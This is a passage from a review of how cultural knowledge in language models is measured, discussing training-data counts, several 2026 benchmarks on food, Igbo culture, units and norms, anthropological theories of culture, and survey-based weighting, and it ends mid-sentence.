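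In FineWeb-CLaR, Al Ghussin and colleagues surveyed evaluation sets and also counted training text by cultural category. They labeled text from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for training models, which together contain 30.9 billion documents. A program used web addresses to assign a region to 25.6% of the documents. For each combination of language and region with enough text, it sampled up to 10,000 documents and grouped them into topics. It then matched each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, and a language model reviewed nearly all the matches.

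Every one of the 266 combinations of category and world region had at least 50 documents, including the 56 for which no evaluation set exists. A complete absence of text therefore cannot explain a low score for any combination. The amount of text still differs between regions by a factor of more than 100, which is consistent with the regional gaps in CulturalBench. Al Ghussin and colleagues did not compare their counts with any model's scores, so they have not tested whether the amount of text explains such gaps.

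The category labels are too unreliable to test whether models know some categories better than others. Two people labelled a sample of 100 topics, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.25. They settled on a category for 85 of the topics, and the final automatic label matched theirs for 22.4% of those. Random choice among 14 categories would match about 7%.

The labels also use the broad categories of Liu and colleagues, which put dishes and festivals together under "concepts", so even perfect labels would not show whether the training text contains more about food or about celebrations. The region labels describe a page's web address, not its subject. An article about Jamaican cooking on an American website could count towards North America or have no region. In 34% of the combinations of language and region, more than half the documents come from a single website.

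Researchers could run a better test by searching the collections for the subject and answer of each test question, such as a dish and its home state, and counting the documents that mention both. They could then compare food and religion using only questions with similar counts. If the gap between the categories disappeared, frequency would be a good explanation for it. The test would work best on models trained mainly on these collections, because the companies that make the leading commercial models do not publish their training text.

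## Does a high score show that a model understands a culture?

A high score on questions about names, dishes and festivals does not by itself show that a model understands a culture. The model may pick the right festival because it knows the festival, because the name sounds local or because the other options look wrong. Even if it knows the festival, it may fail to use that knowledge when a user needs it. Several studies from 2026 help to distinguish these possibilities.

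### Names and wording as surface cues

A surface cue is a name or wording that identifies a culture but can be used without understanding it. For example, a model can make a story look French by setting it in Paris and calling the baker Monsieur Léon, which takes little knowledge of France. Feng and colleagues measured how much the cultural character of models' writing depends on such cues.

Twelve models completed sentences and wrote stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese, producing 89,253 outputs. From the stories and reports, an automated system extracted 4,562 cultural markers in ten categories, such as "New York", "croissant" and "Moon Festival". A language model then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly each marker belonged to the cultural setting of each language. On average, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the setting of the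 language they were written in than for the other two. This result alone could seem to show that models adapt to a culture.

Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the language of the text from a marker alone. They repeated this after translating the markers into English, and again after replacing names in the translations with the word "entity".

| Version of the marker | Source language guessed correctly |
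|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| Translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

The first drop is unsurprising, since Chinese characters identify the language. The second drop shows that names accounted for about two-fifths of the classifier's remaining advantage over guessing.

However, masking also removed real cultural content. The program looked for events, organisations and works of art as well as people and places, so "Thanksgiving" could disappear along with "Ms. Brown". Names are cultural elements on the twelve-category list, and someone who knows what Ilha Grande meant to people in Rio knows something about the culture. Masking also left some easy clues in place, such as "croissant", which is as easy a clue as "Paris". The 55.8% is therefore not a measure of understanding either. Feng and colleagues say that their results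 do not show cultural competence. Only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained a marker.

For test makers, the lesson is mainly about scoring. A test that counts local names and dishes in a model's writing will reward decoration.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

*CAB-Igbo* pairs multiple-choice with open questions about Nigeria's Igbo people, covering family, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs, and manners. The questions come from community sources, and native speakers checked them. In the open version, the model must explain the answer in two to four sentences.

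The wrong options represent particular mistakes, such as applying a Western norm, confusing the Igbo with another people or generalising about Africa. One question is about a proverb on sharing resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. In the option that applies a Western norm, people must divide resources into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism".

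*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* compares models' multiple-choice answers with their explanations on the same 59 questions, each asked in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, chose the right option 97.2% of the time, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

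Poor command of Igbo does not explain the gap. When the questions were entirely in English, only 4% of the models' explanations were correct, and 93% were mostly invented. For six of the eight models, switching from English to Igbo did not significantly change the accuracy of the explanations. Gemini's explanations were more accurate in Igbo.

The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. In English, Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.0% of the full set correctly, and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African languages, answered 99.5%. A reader who knows nothing about the Igbo could probably reject "absolute egalitarianism" as the meaning of a traditional proverb. Giving models the options without the questions would show how much of the score comes from such wording.

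The open answers have the opposite problem, because the marking was strict. One linguist, a native speaker, marked them for accuracy from 0 to 2. Gemini's average of 0.531 implies that only about two of its 177 answers received the middle mark, so the scale was almost pass or fail. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the other models' answers, it gave much higher marks for accuracy, and its marks agreed poorly with the linguist's (a weighted kappa below 0.12).

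The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the gap exists. Even a marker who accepted ten times as many of GPT-4o mini's explanations would pass only 23% of them.

### Knowing a fact and using it

In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that models often have knowledge about food that they cannot apply. Their set has 4,870 questions in ten languages about 587 dishes from a Chinese recipe website, with photographs of the finished dishes and the cooking steps. A typical task is to match a photograph to a recipe.

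The leading models scored between 94% and 97% when choosing from four options. Their scores fell by 10 to 24 points when they had to judge whether a single pairing was right, even though guessing succeeds more often on such questions. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 96.2% to 72.5%. A model can answer a four-option question by finding the best match, but to judge a single pairing it has to decide whether the match is good enough, so a general tendency to say yes or no will also lower its score.

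To keep the format constant, Zeng and colleagues also gave eight models photographs of Chinese dishes and asked which of four regional cuisines each dish came from. Scores ranged from 38.1% to 56.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 48.9%, compared with 96.6% on the standard four-option questions.

The two tasks in this comparison share a format but require different knowledge, since one involves matching a photograph to a recipe and the other involves telling Anhui cooking from Shandong cooking. People find the second task hard too, and the majority answer of the human participants was right 69.0% of the time. GPT-5.1's drop of nearly 48 points is therefore partly due to the second task being harder.

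A model with partial knowledge should tend to mistake a cuisine for a related one, such as Cantonese for Hakka. But only 9.8% to 22.4% of the errors were between cuisines in the same family, about the same as the 18.1% expected from random choice. Accuracy was 78.4% for Sichuan dishes, which are often red with chilli oil, and 18.8% for Anhui dishes, which have few distinctive visual features.

In the best test of whether the models had the knowledge, Zeng and colleagues gave three models the names of the dishes instead of photographs, after deleting any words that identified the cuisine. The questions and options were otherwise the same.

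| Model | Photograph only | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned which region a dish comes from but cannot retrieve this from a picture. The models may instead have failed to recognise the dish, since many braised dishes look alike and the name identifies the dish. Adding the name to the photograph raised scores by 10 to 14 points, which fits both explanations. Either way, the gap between having the knowledge and using it is closer to 7 to 18 points than to 48.

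Units of measurement allow a cleaner test, because a country's units are standardised and models almost certainly know them. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations that only hint at the user's country, for example by mentioning that the user bought a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asks a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. The model should answer a French user in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. Other questions cover distance, speed, size and prices.

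In a separate task, the models named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as hints were added. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units about as often as they identified the country. These models could already identify the country and knew which units it used, but had failed to connect the two. Smaller models still fell short with the same instruction.

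Customs seem harder to apply than units. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests how models answer health questions from invented users who follow particular cultural norms. No model did well, even when the prompt stated which norms the user followed. The more closely a user followed their culture's norms, the less the models adapted. Asking the models to reason about culture first helped only slightly.

### Looking for patterns across countries

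Another approach tests whether a model knows how cultures resemble and differ from one another. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, argues that this knowledge matters more than knowing many facts, because a model will always have users from cultures it knows little about. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this knowledge across 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. The fullest public account of the experiments is *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

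The method draws on Cultural Consensus Theory, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and colleagues published in 1986. The theory infers a group's shared beliefs from patterns of agreement, without an answer key. It assumes that people who know their culture well tend to give the same answers, while people who do not know it guess in different ways. After a correction for lucky guesses, the expected agreement between two people is the product of their competences:

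agreement between *i* and *j* = *Dᵢ* × *Dⱼ*

Suppose Ana and Bea have a corrected agreement of 0.72, Ana and Carl 0.45, and Bea and Carl 0.40. Only competences of 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Bea and 0.5 for Carl produce all three figures. With more people, a program searches for the competences that best fit all the pairs. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains that the last step is to estimate what the group believes by averaging everyone's answers, giving more weight to the more competent people.

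This works only if the group shares one set of beliefs. If half the people follow one tradition and half another, no single set of competences will fit, and the table of agreements will contain two clusters.

The 2026 paper looks for clusters of this sort among countries. For each domain, the researchers asked a model the same question about all 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer. They then compared the countries' probabilities to see which countries the model treats as alike. Two numbers summarise the result. Effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns there are. If *pₖ* is the share of the overall structure that belongs to pattern *k*, the usual formula is

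effective rank = exp(−Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*)

The first number is 1 if all countries are alike and 170 if no two have anything in common. The second number, the spectral gap ratio, is high when countries largely agree and low when they do not. Domains fall into four types based on these two numbers.

| Distinct patterns | Agreement between countries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High | House numbers, which look similar everywhere |
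| Many | Low | Currency, since most countries have their own |
| Many | High | Food, with shared staples and local variations |
| Few | Low | Religion, with a few large blocs |

For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Newer models trained to follow instructions came closer to the human ranking than older ones, but larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

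According to MBZUAI, all eight models placed food with currency, as if each country's cooking had nothing in common with its neighbours'. The human ranking only weakly supports calling this a mistake. People also put national dishes near currency at the country-specific end, and only convenience foods near the common end. They ranked how much answers vary, which does not show whether they think countries form clusters. Still, it is hard to believe that the foods of, say, Syria and Lebanon have as little in common as their banknotes. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models also err in the other direction, making societies' norms look too similar.

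### How well did the measure predict useful help?

The researchers tested the measure on recipe recommendations. Ten volunteers described their breakfast habits, and GPT-4o played users based on these descriptions in 1,200 conversations with six models. An automated judge scored how well the final recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand the user before recommending it.

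The Llama models, which had scored well on the structural measure, produced better questions and more suitable recipes. Google's Gemma models did worse, although they were strong on older tests of factual knowledge. Aya-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, improved only when prompted to ask about the user's background. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* concludes that the structural measure "better predicts" this kind of help than existing measures, but neither its abstract nor the university's article gives the size of the difference.

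The 1,200 conversations involved only six models, and the strength of the evidence about which score predicts a model's helpfulness depends on the number of models. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models also came in families, so the result may arise because Llama models tend to ask more questions than Gemma models, for reasons unrelated to culture.

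Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and they ranked the models much as the judge had. But they found the recipes repetitive, often clichés or minor variations on one dish. Even the models that scored best did not give very good help.

### Is factual knowledge still necessary?

Defenders of factual tests can accept most of this criticism. They reply, as Chen and colleagues do about their own questions, that factual knowledge is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

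These studies are good evidence that factual knowledge is not sufficient for understanding a culture. The models in Miao and colleagues' tests had information about the units and the user's country but often failed to combine it, and Gemma's strong factual knowledge did not lead to better recipes.

Direct evidence that factual knowledge is necessary is scarcer. Zou et al. (2026) found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to cultural knowledge and switched them off, which selectively lowered performance on tasks that depend on culture. This comes closest to an experimental test of whether the knowledge is necessary, but removing such a pattern is cruder than removing a single fact, such as the ingredients of a dish.

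A model might also compensate for missing facts by looking them up or asking the user. Search has helped only a little so far. In Chen and colleagues' test, it added 4 to 5 points for two models, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. They attribute this partly to search engines indexing local sources poorly and partly to models misusing the results. Asking helped in the recipe test, but the volunteers' complaints suggest its limits, since a model still has to know some dishes after a user has said what they like for breakfast.

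Both remedies also require the model to detect when it lacks a fact, since high confidence in a wrong answer gives it no reason to search or ask. But most of the models that Chen and colleagues examined were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

If the reply is right, low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that fails questions about what people eat at a festival is unlikely to plan a suitable menu for it, unless the low score comes from rigid marking or poor command of the language. A model that answers those questions correctly may still plan a poor menu.

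Test makers could check whether a model uses the facts it recalls by testing each fact twice, once with a direct question and once with a request that depends on it. They might ask what *canjica* means in Recife, then write a request for a canjica shopping list from a user who mentions living there. A model that answers the first question correctly but lists dried white corn instead of fresh corn has recalled the fact without using it. If models often got the list right after missing the direct question, that would count against the claim that the fact is necessary.

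## What do the categories leave out?

A test with questions about names, dishes and festivals covers only those subjects, however well the questions are written. The twelve-category list omits several subjects and separates things that people connect in daily life. It also has no place for differences within a country, change over time, or whom a custom applies to.

### Subjects without a category

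Clothing, kinship and gestures would be easy to add, because they suit the same sort of question as food. A test maker could ask what a *bisht* is (a cloak that Arab men wear), whether Mandarin uses one word for older and younger brothers (it uses two), or what a flick of the fingers under the chin means in parts of Italy (a refusal or dismissal).

Manners and values are harder to test. Some questions about politeness have a clear answer, but many depend on who is speaking to whom. Values vary between people in the same country, so test writers can ask what share of Americans in a survey valued self-reliance, but not just whether Americans value it.

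Humour hardly fits a list of facts. Someone can name every famous comedian in a country and still not notice that a neighbour is joking.

### Hall's three levels of culture

Manners are also hard to test because people follow many rules they cannot state. In *The Silent Language*, the anthropologist Edward Hall (1959) describes asking Americans going abroad for the rule on using first names. They offered a few vague suggestions and then got stuck. A test maker who asked local people for facts about manners would probably never hear about such a rule.

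Although the "cultural iceberg" often carries Hall's name, in this book he attributes the image to other anthropologists. Hall found two-part divisions, such as visible and hidden culture, hard to build on and proposed three levels, which he illustrates with skiing:

- **Formal:** In a snowy Colorado town, everyone skied to get around in winter, and nobody questioned it. People learn formal behaviour by being corrected, as when a parent says "Boys don't do that".
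- **Informal:** Weekend skiers from Denver skied for fun and could tell a beginner little more than "You'll get the hang of it". People learn informal behaviour by imitation, often without noticing.
- **Technical:** Experts analysed films of skiers in the Alps and broke the movements into parts that an instructor could explain. People learn technical behaviour from explicit teaching.

Kabir and colleagues cite a later book by Hall and call the technical level visible, the formal level semi-visible and the informal level invisible. They count food, art and institutions as visible, rituals as semi-visible, and individualism and attitudes to time as invisible. The table extends these labels to the twelve categories.

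| Level | On the twelve-category list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Toponyms, anthroponyms, entertainment, transport, fictional characters, legal system, institutions, measuring system, food and drink, scholastic references | Clothing, architecture |
| Semi-visible | Religious celebrations; the part of dialect that people correct, such as grammar | Manners, rules about dress |
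| Invisible | The part of dialect that people pick up unawares, such as tone of voice | When to use a first name, how close to stand, self-reliance |

The placement reflects the questions usually written for each category. Hall held that all three levels are present in any activity. At a meal, for example, the dish has a name, there may be a rule about whether a guest should finish it, and people have a feeling for when it is time to leave. Questions about food and drink are mostly about the dish's name.

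Kabir and colleagues report that models do worse as culture becomes less visible, but this is clear only in the partial scores. The models' exact scores for identifying cultural terms were lowest at the semi-visible level.

The results for individual subjects suggest another explanation. The eight models identified 56% to 75% of the terms for food and drink and 58% to 73% of those for rituals, but only 19% to 33% of those for "appropriacy", which includes not asking about someone's weight. Rituals and appropriacy are both semi-visible, but a ritual such as Halloween has a name and a rule of tact usually does not. Whether an element has a name may therefore matter more than how visible it is. If so, a list of mostly named things will make models look more knowledgeable than they are.

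### Connections between elements

People do not always divide life into the same categories as the list. Hall notes that the Navajo regarded medicine, sport and entertainment as religious activities, so a question about a Navajo game might belong under religion.

What people may eat often depends on the time, who they are and who cooked the food. During Ramadan, a healthy adult Muslim may eat dates after sunset but not at noon, while young children and travellers need not fast. In parts of India, caste has traditionally governed whose cooking a person may accept. A question about the ingredients of a dish would not test whether a model knows either rule.

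One example in *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines food, a gesture and funerals. Standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice is rude at a Chinese table because it recalls a funeral ritual. The social branch of Liu and colleagues' scheme has headings for relationships and context, but putting the example under separate headings would not record why the gesture offends.

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz argues in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) that culture consists of meanings like these. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys each contract their right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to make fun of it.

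A thin description reports only the movement, which would look the same on camera each time. A **thick description** explains what the movement means to the people involved, including the shared code that makes it a signal, a joke or a rehearsal. The imitation is funny only to someone who recognises what the boy is mocking, so a list of jokes would be a poor test of humour.

Geertz also tells a story from Morocco in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen could claim several times the value of his goods, and with a local sheikh's help he obtained sheep from the raiders' tribe. French officers then accused him of spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. Cohen and the tribes saw the sheep as compensation, while the French saw them as a sign of treachery. A test item could ask what the payment was called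 (*'ar*), but one agreed answer could not cover what the sheep meant to each group.

Adilazuarda and colleagues apply the distinction to research on language models. They consider a statement such as "people of type X believe Y" thin because it omits those people's own view of why they believe it. By that standard, most questions in cultural evaluation sets are thin.

### Differences within a country and over time

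A category score for a country or a language groups together people who live differently. About 71% of Bengali speakers are Muslim and 28% are Hindu, according to Kabir and colleagues, so knowing that a family speaks Bengali is not enough to tell which festivals it celebrates. Customs also differ by class and region. "Tea" means a drink throughout England, but many northern and working-class families also use the word for their evening meal.

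Treating the most common answer as the correct one hides differences within a region. Suppose 60% of a region's people eat dinner at seven and 40% at nine. If a test maker asks five people at random, there is about a 68% chance that most of them will say seven and a 32% chance that most will say nine, which would make the minority's habit the correct answer. In either case, the test would count one of the two habits as wrong.

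Migration adds differences between generations. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) cites a study of Asian American high school students who sometimes imitated a foreign accent. A student might do this at home to accommodate her immigrant parents and at school to mock someone. A label such as "Asian American English" would cover both uses without distinguishing them.

Customs and their associations also change at different speeds. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. According to Zhou and colleagues, this image came from the city's industrial working class, much of it from immigrant families, but many residents now work in health care or higher education. Unless an evaluation set dates its answers, nobody can tell whether a model's different answer is wrong or just more up to date.

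### The argument of "Culture is not trivia"

Zhou and colleagues argue that many of these omissions occur because researchers build tests without a theory of culture. Their argument begins with what researchers want a model to do, which is to adapt to a user's culture, avoid stereotypes, cover many cultures, and know each one in depth. Pursuing one goal often limits progress on another, as when a survey of fifty countries includes only a few questions about each.

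They then examine the limitations that researchers acknowledge in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. The most common is covering too few cultures (40% of papers). Others are ignoring differences within a group (28%), possibly collecting stereotypes as knowledge (14%), and treating culture as static (12%). These figures include only the limitations researchers admitted, so the faults themselves may be more common.

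For a theory, Zhou and colleagues turn to five principles from the linguists Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall:

- **Emergence:** people create identity through interaction.
- **Positionality:** identity exists at several levels at once, from nationality to a role in a single conversation.
- **Indexicality:** words and other signs point to an identity.
- **Relationality:** an identity gets its meaning from its relation to other identities.
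- **Partialness:** every account of an identity is incomplete.

The third principle supports their most specific criticism. An American who says "pop" for a fizzy drink is probably from the Midwest. Once other Americans notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" itself becomes cultural knowledge. That knowledge is about what people associate with Midwesterners, and it can outlast the habit.

Datasets of online comments, such as CultureBank, collect statements of this second kind. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these datasets mainly record stereotypes, in the linguist William Labov's sense of speech habits that people comment on. Such stereotypes can be true, but the data reflect the commenters' view of the world and omit every habit that nobody remarks on.

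The criticism is convincing for collections of comments about culture shock, but weaker for other sources. Brazilian employers have to pay into the FGTS fund regardless of what people say about the country, and a person who reports what they had for breakfast is not describing a stereotype. Zhou and colleagues also accept that associations are worth knowing. Their argument shows that a list of facts is an incomplete account of a culture, but it does not show that the facts are false or useless.

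They recommend **localisation**, which means adapting a particular product for a particular audience. The developers of a health chatbot, for instance, might find that differences in medical literacy matter more than nationality. Localisation would change which lists researchers need, but they would still need some. An image generator that has to show the local currency, for example, still requires a list of currencies.

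### A review of 20 evaluation sets

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case by examining 20 hand-picked evaluation sets. It finds four ways of framing culture. Culture as knowledge means facts and traditions that someone can recall. Culture as preference means shared values and attitudes, usually taken from surveys. Culture as dynamics, also called performance, means what people do and say in a particular situation. Culture as bias concerns stereotypes and discrimination in a model's output. Tests built on the twelve categories belong under knowledge. The paper recommends combining all four framings.

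They also identify six recurring faults. The table shows how many evaluation sets they mark for each fault. The counts are out of the 21 sets in their table, although they mention only 20 in the text.

| Fault | Example | Sets marked |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on sources that favour Western, urban internet users | Social Chemistry 101 draws on Reddit | 20 |
| Letting a few annotators stand for a whole group | BLEnD uses annotators to represent regions | 16 |
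| Reducing moral judgement to survey answers | MoralBench turns ethical views into scores | 7 |
| Treating a country as a culture | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 6 |
| Assuming that people agree | NormAd treats the majority's judgement as correct | 6 |
| Removing the context | CulturalAtlas presents customs as isolated facts | 4 |

The counts cannot show how common these faults are across the field, since the sample is not random and some of the marks are doubtful. CulturalBench is not marked for treating countries as cultures, although it sorts its questions by country or region. It is marked for relying on internet sources, but people wrote its questions from their own lives. CoCo-LM, one of the 21 entries, is a method of training language models, not an evaluation set. The six faults are more useful as a checklist for designing a test.

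### Whom does a custom bind?

Many tests attach a custom to a country without recording whether outsiders have to follow it. Liang and colleagues examined this by building ScopeBench, a set of 3,323 norms. Of these, 2,348 are specific to a culture in one of 49 countries, and 975 are universal, such as the ban on torture. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidates, and the researchers kept a norm if at least two annotators confirmed its proposed label. When two other people labelled 100 of the norms from scratch, their Cohen's kappa was 0.78. Agreement was easier because the researchers had already removed overlapping and disputed norms, but the result suggests that a test could reliably record whether outsiders have to follow a norm.

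A model can misjudge who a norm applies to in three ways. **Scope inflation** means treating a local norm as universal, **scope deflation** means treating a universal norm as local, and **scope displacement** means assigning a norm to the wrong culture. When 21 models labelled the norms, none inflated more than 8% of the local ones, but the share of universal norms they deflated ranged from 0.2% to 70%.

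In another experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote statements that each contained one of these mistakes, and the models assessed them. A response counted as harmful if the model accepted the mistake or gave further wrong advice. Models responded harmfully to 2% to 17% of the inflated statements, 41% to 71% of the displaced ones and 44% to 87% of the deflated ones. How well a model labelled the norms did not predict how it handled the statements (correlation of 0.09), which is another sign that models often fail to apply their knowledge.

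The results depend on the labels, and both have weaknesses. A statement that presents the ban on torture as one country's custom may still be true of that country, so a model that accepts it is not necessarily wrong. About two-thirds of the universal norms come from existing safety and ethics datasets. Their sources include Social Chemistry 101, which AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise for reflecting the views of Reddit users. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that calling a norm universal is a moral position that some people dispute.

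Each specific norm has a single source country, but neighbouring countries often share customs. Standing chopsticks upright in food is rude in Japan as well as China, but if the source country was China, a model that linked the norm to Japan would be marked wrong. When models were tested on one country at a time, they linked up to 33% of the specific norms to a country other than the source. They confused neighbouring countries more often than distant ones, as we would expect if neighbours share customs.

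ScopeBench also records which demographic group each norm affects, which may be more useful for everyday advice than the division into universal and specific norms. For example, someone planning lunch during Ramadan needs to know whether the fast applies to children, travellers and guests.

### Which gaps would more categories fill?

Geertz called collecting, counting and classifying culture "escapes" from the work of interpreting it. But he admitted that interpretations of culture tend to go without systematic assessment, because a reader either sees the point or does not. He considered this unacceptable in a field that claims to be a science.

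Lists are easier to mark than a thick description of Festa Junina. If an answer key says that *canjica* in Recife is a smooth corn pudding, anyone can check this with people there, correct the key if it is wrong, and put the question to ten models.

Readers can also see what a published list lacks. Adilazuarda and colleagues found the gap in coverage of kinship by checking existing tests against such a list. They call it "wholly sensible" to use concrete stand-ins for culture, since no single definition is practical enough to measure. They add that tests based on these stand-ins are necessary but not sufficient, and ask for studies of how people in particular places, such as journalists in Africa, use language models.

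More categories would repair only some of the omissions.

| Omission | Would more categories help? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, kinship, gestures | Yes | Local people to write and check the questions |
| Manners, values | Partly | Specific situations, and answers that record disagreement |
| Humour and other meanings that depend on context | Hardly | Open answers and human markers |
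| Connections between elements | No | Questions that combine two or more elements |
| Differences within a country | No | Answers from people of different regions, classes and ages |
| Change over time | No | A date for each answer and regular revision |
| Whom a custom binds | No | A record of the group and its exceptions |

Rules that people cannot state, such as the one about first names, require a different way of collecting answers. Hall observed that people notice such rules when someone breaks them. A test maker could therefore describe several conversations and ask local people which use of a first name sounds wrong, without asking why.

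Covering differences within a country takes a lot of work. Three regions, three age groups and two classes make 18 groups. With twelve categories and 50 separate questions for each group and category, one country would need 10,800 questions. It would be less work to write 600 questions, put them to five people from each group (90 people in all), and record separate answers only where the groups differ. Five people are too few to describe a group precisely, but their answers would reveal the largest differences.

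Some meanings arise only as people interact. Zhou and colleagues discuss a conversation between two Latina students from rival gangs in the United States. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells her in English not to speak Spanish because Lupe's Spanish is not good enough. Lupe is using Spanish to assert that she is Mexican, and Patricia rejects that claim. A test could ask a model to explain the conversation, but markers would have to accept more than one reasonable interpretation.

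## Who decides which elements count?

Researchers chose nearly all the categories described so far, and the people whose cultures the tests cover had little say in them. Test makers can involve those people by asking what matters to them or letting them choose the questions. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 tried one or the other, and their results often differ from what a researcher would list.

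### What people in 13 countries chose

Between September 2024 and January 2025, Google surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries about culture and generative AI. As *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* reports, respondents described in their own words what culture means and which artefacts and practices they consider most important. From a list of 19 social identities, they also picked the three that matter most when they think about culture.

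Overall, 48% picked religion or tradition, 39% family, 36% nationality and 34% ethnicity or tribe. Education (29%) and the area where a person lives (25%) came next. The table gives the four leading answers by country.

| Country | Religion or tradition | Family | Nationality | Ethnicity or tribe | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 53% | 41% | 46% | 27% | Religion or tradition |
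| Cameroon | 71% | 36% | 29% | 64% | Religion or tradition |
| France | 40% | 44% | 43% | 17% | Family |
| Germany | 50% | 44% | 41% | 23% | Religion or tradition |
| India | 57% | 40% | 38% | 25% | Religion or tradition |
| Indonesia | 68% | 18% | 42% | 74% | Ethnicity or tribe |
| Italy | 32% | 44% | 30% | 12% | Education (60%) |
| Japan | 43% | 18% | 30% | 46% | Area where I live (53%) |
| Mexico | 51% | 44% | 48% | 26% | Religion or tradition |
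| Nigeria | 60% | 42% | 27% | 70% | Ethnicity or tribe |
| South Korea | 32% | 40% | 31% | 33% | Family |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 36% | 29% | 30% | Religion or tradition |
| United States | 40% | 48% | 34% | 33% | Family |

The paper ranks religion or tradition in the top three everywhere, but in South Korea it came behind family, ethnicity and area. The paper also describes weighting the answers by population, but its overall figure of 48% is the unweighted share of respondents (2,729 of 5,629), which gives Germany about as much influence as India. Weighting by population would raise the figure to roughly 54%.

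Some of the national samples are weak. Cameroon had 56 respondents, so its figure for religion has a margin of error of about 12 points. Everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35. The survey also recruited residents regardless of background, and one respondent in the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are migrants, named the pyramids as part of their culture.

These answers are more useful for deciding how to divide people into groups than for deciding which topics to test. Most test makers group people by country, but only 36% of respondents chose nationality. In Indonesia and Nigeria, a test that separated ethnic groups would come closer to how people see their own culture.

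The survey cannot show whether religion matters more than food or language, because food and language were not on the list. In the open answers, people named foods, such as *feijoada* in Brazil, and languages, such as Igbo and Yoruba in Nigeria. The option "religion or tradition" is also very broad. Someone with no religion could choose it because of a family custom at New Year.

The share of respondents who said that generative AI should never represent certain aspects of their culture ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Their examples included prayers and ancestral libations. A test maker who lets local people decide what counts may therefore have to leave out elements that those people consider central.

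### Turning answers into weights

In *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), van Liemt, Davani and colleagues used the open answers about important artefacts and practices to work out how much each part of a culture matters to its people. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the answers from nine of the 13 countries into 11 facets: architecture and physical spaces, cuisine, communication, fashion, events, important figures, performance and art, religious rituals, social customs, sports, and values (which include norms, beliefs and morality).

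The importance of facet *j* in a country is its share of the labels:

*vⱼ* = labels for facet *j* / all labels for the country

The table shows six of the facets for three countries, with the average for all nine.

| Facet | France | India | Italy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 35.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Social customs | 10.0% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
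| Cuisine | 14.3% | 1.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Values | 5.3% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Performance and art | 9.4% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| Religious rituals | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe each country. They used 85 differently worded prompts, such as "Tell me about Japan", and collected five answers to each, or 425 per country from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded which facets each answer mentioned. If *xᵢⱼ* is 1 when answer *i* mentions facet *j* and 0 when it does not, the model's emphasis on that facet is

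*v̂ⱼ* = Σᵢ *xᵢⱼ* / Σₖ Σᵢ *xᵢₖ*

This is the number of answers that mention the facet, divided by the total mentions of all facets. If every answer about France mentioned all 11 facets, each facet would get 1/11, or about 9%.

One measure of how well the two sets of figures match is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they have the same proportions:

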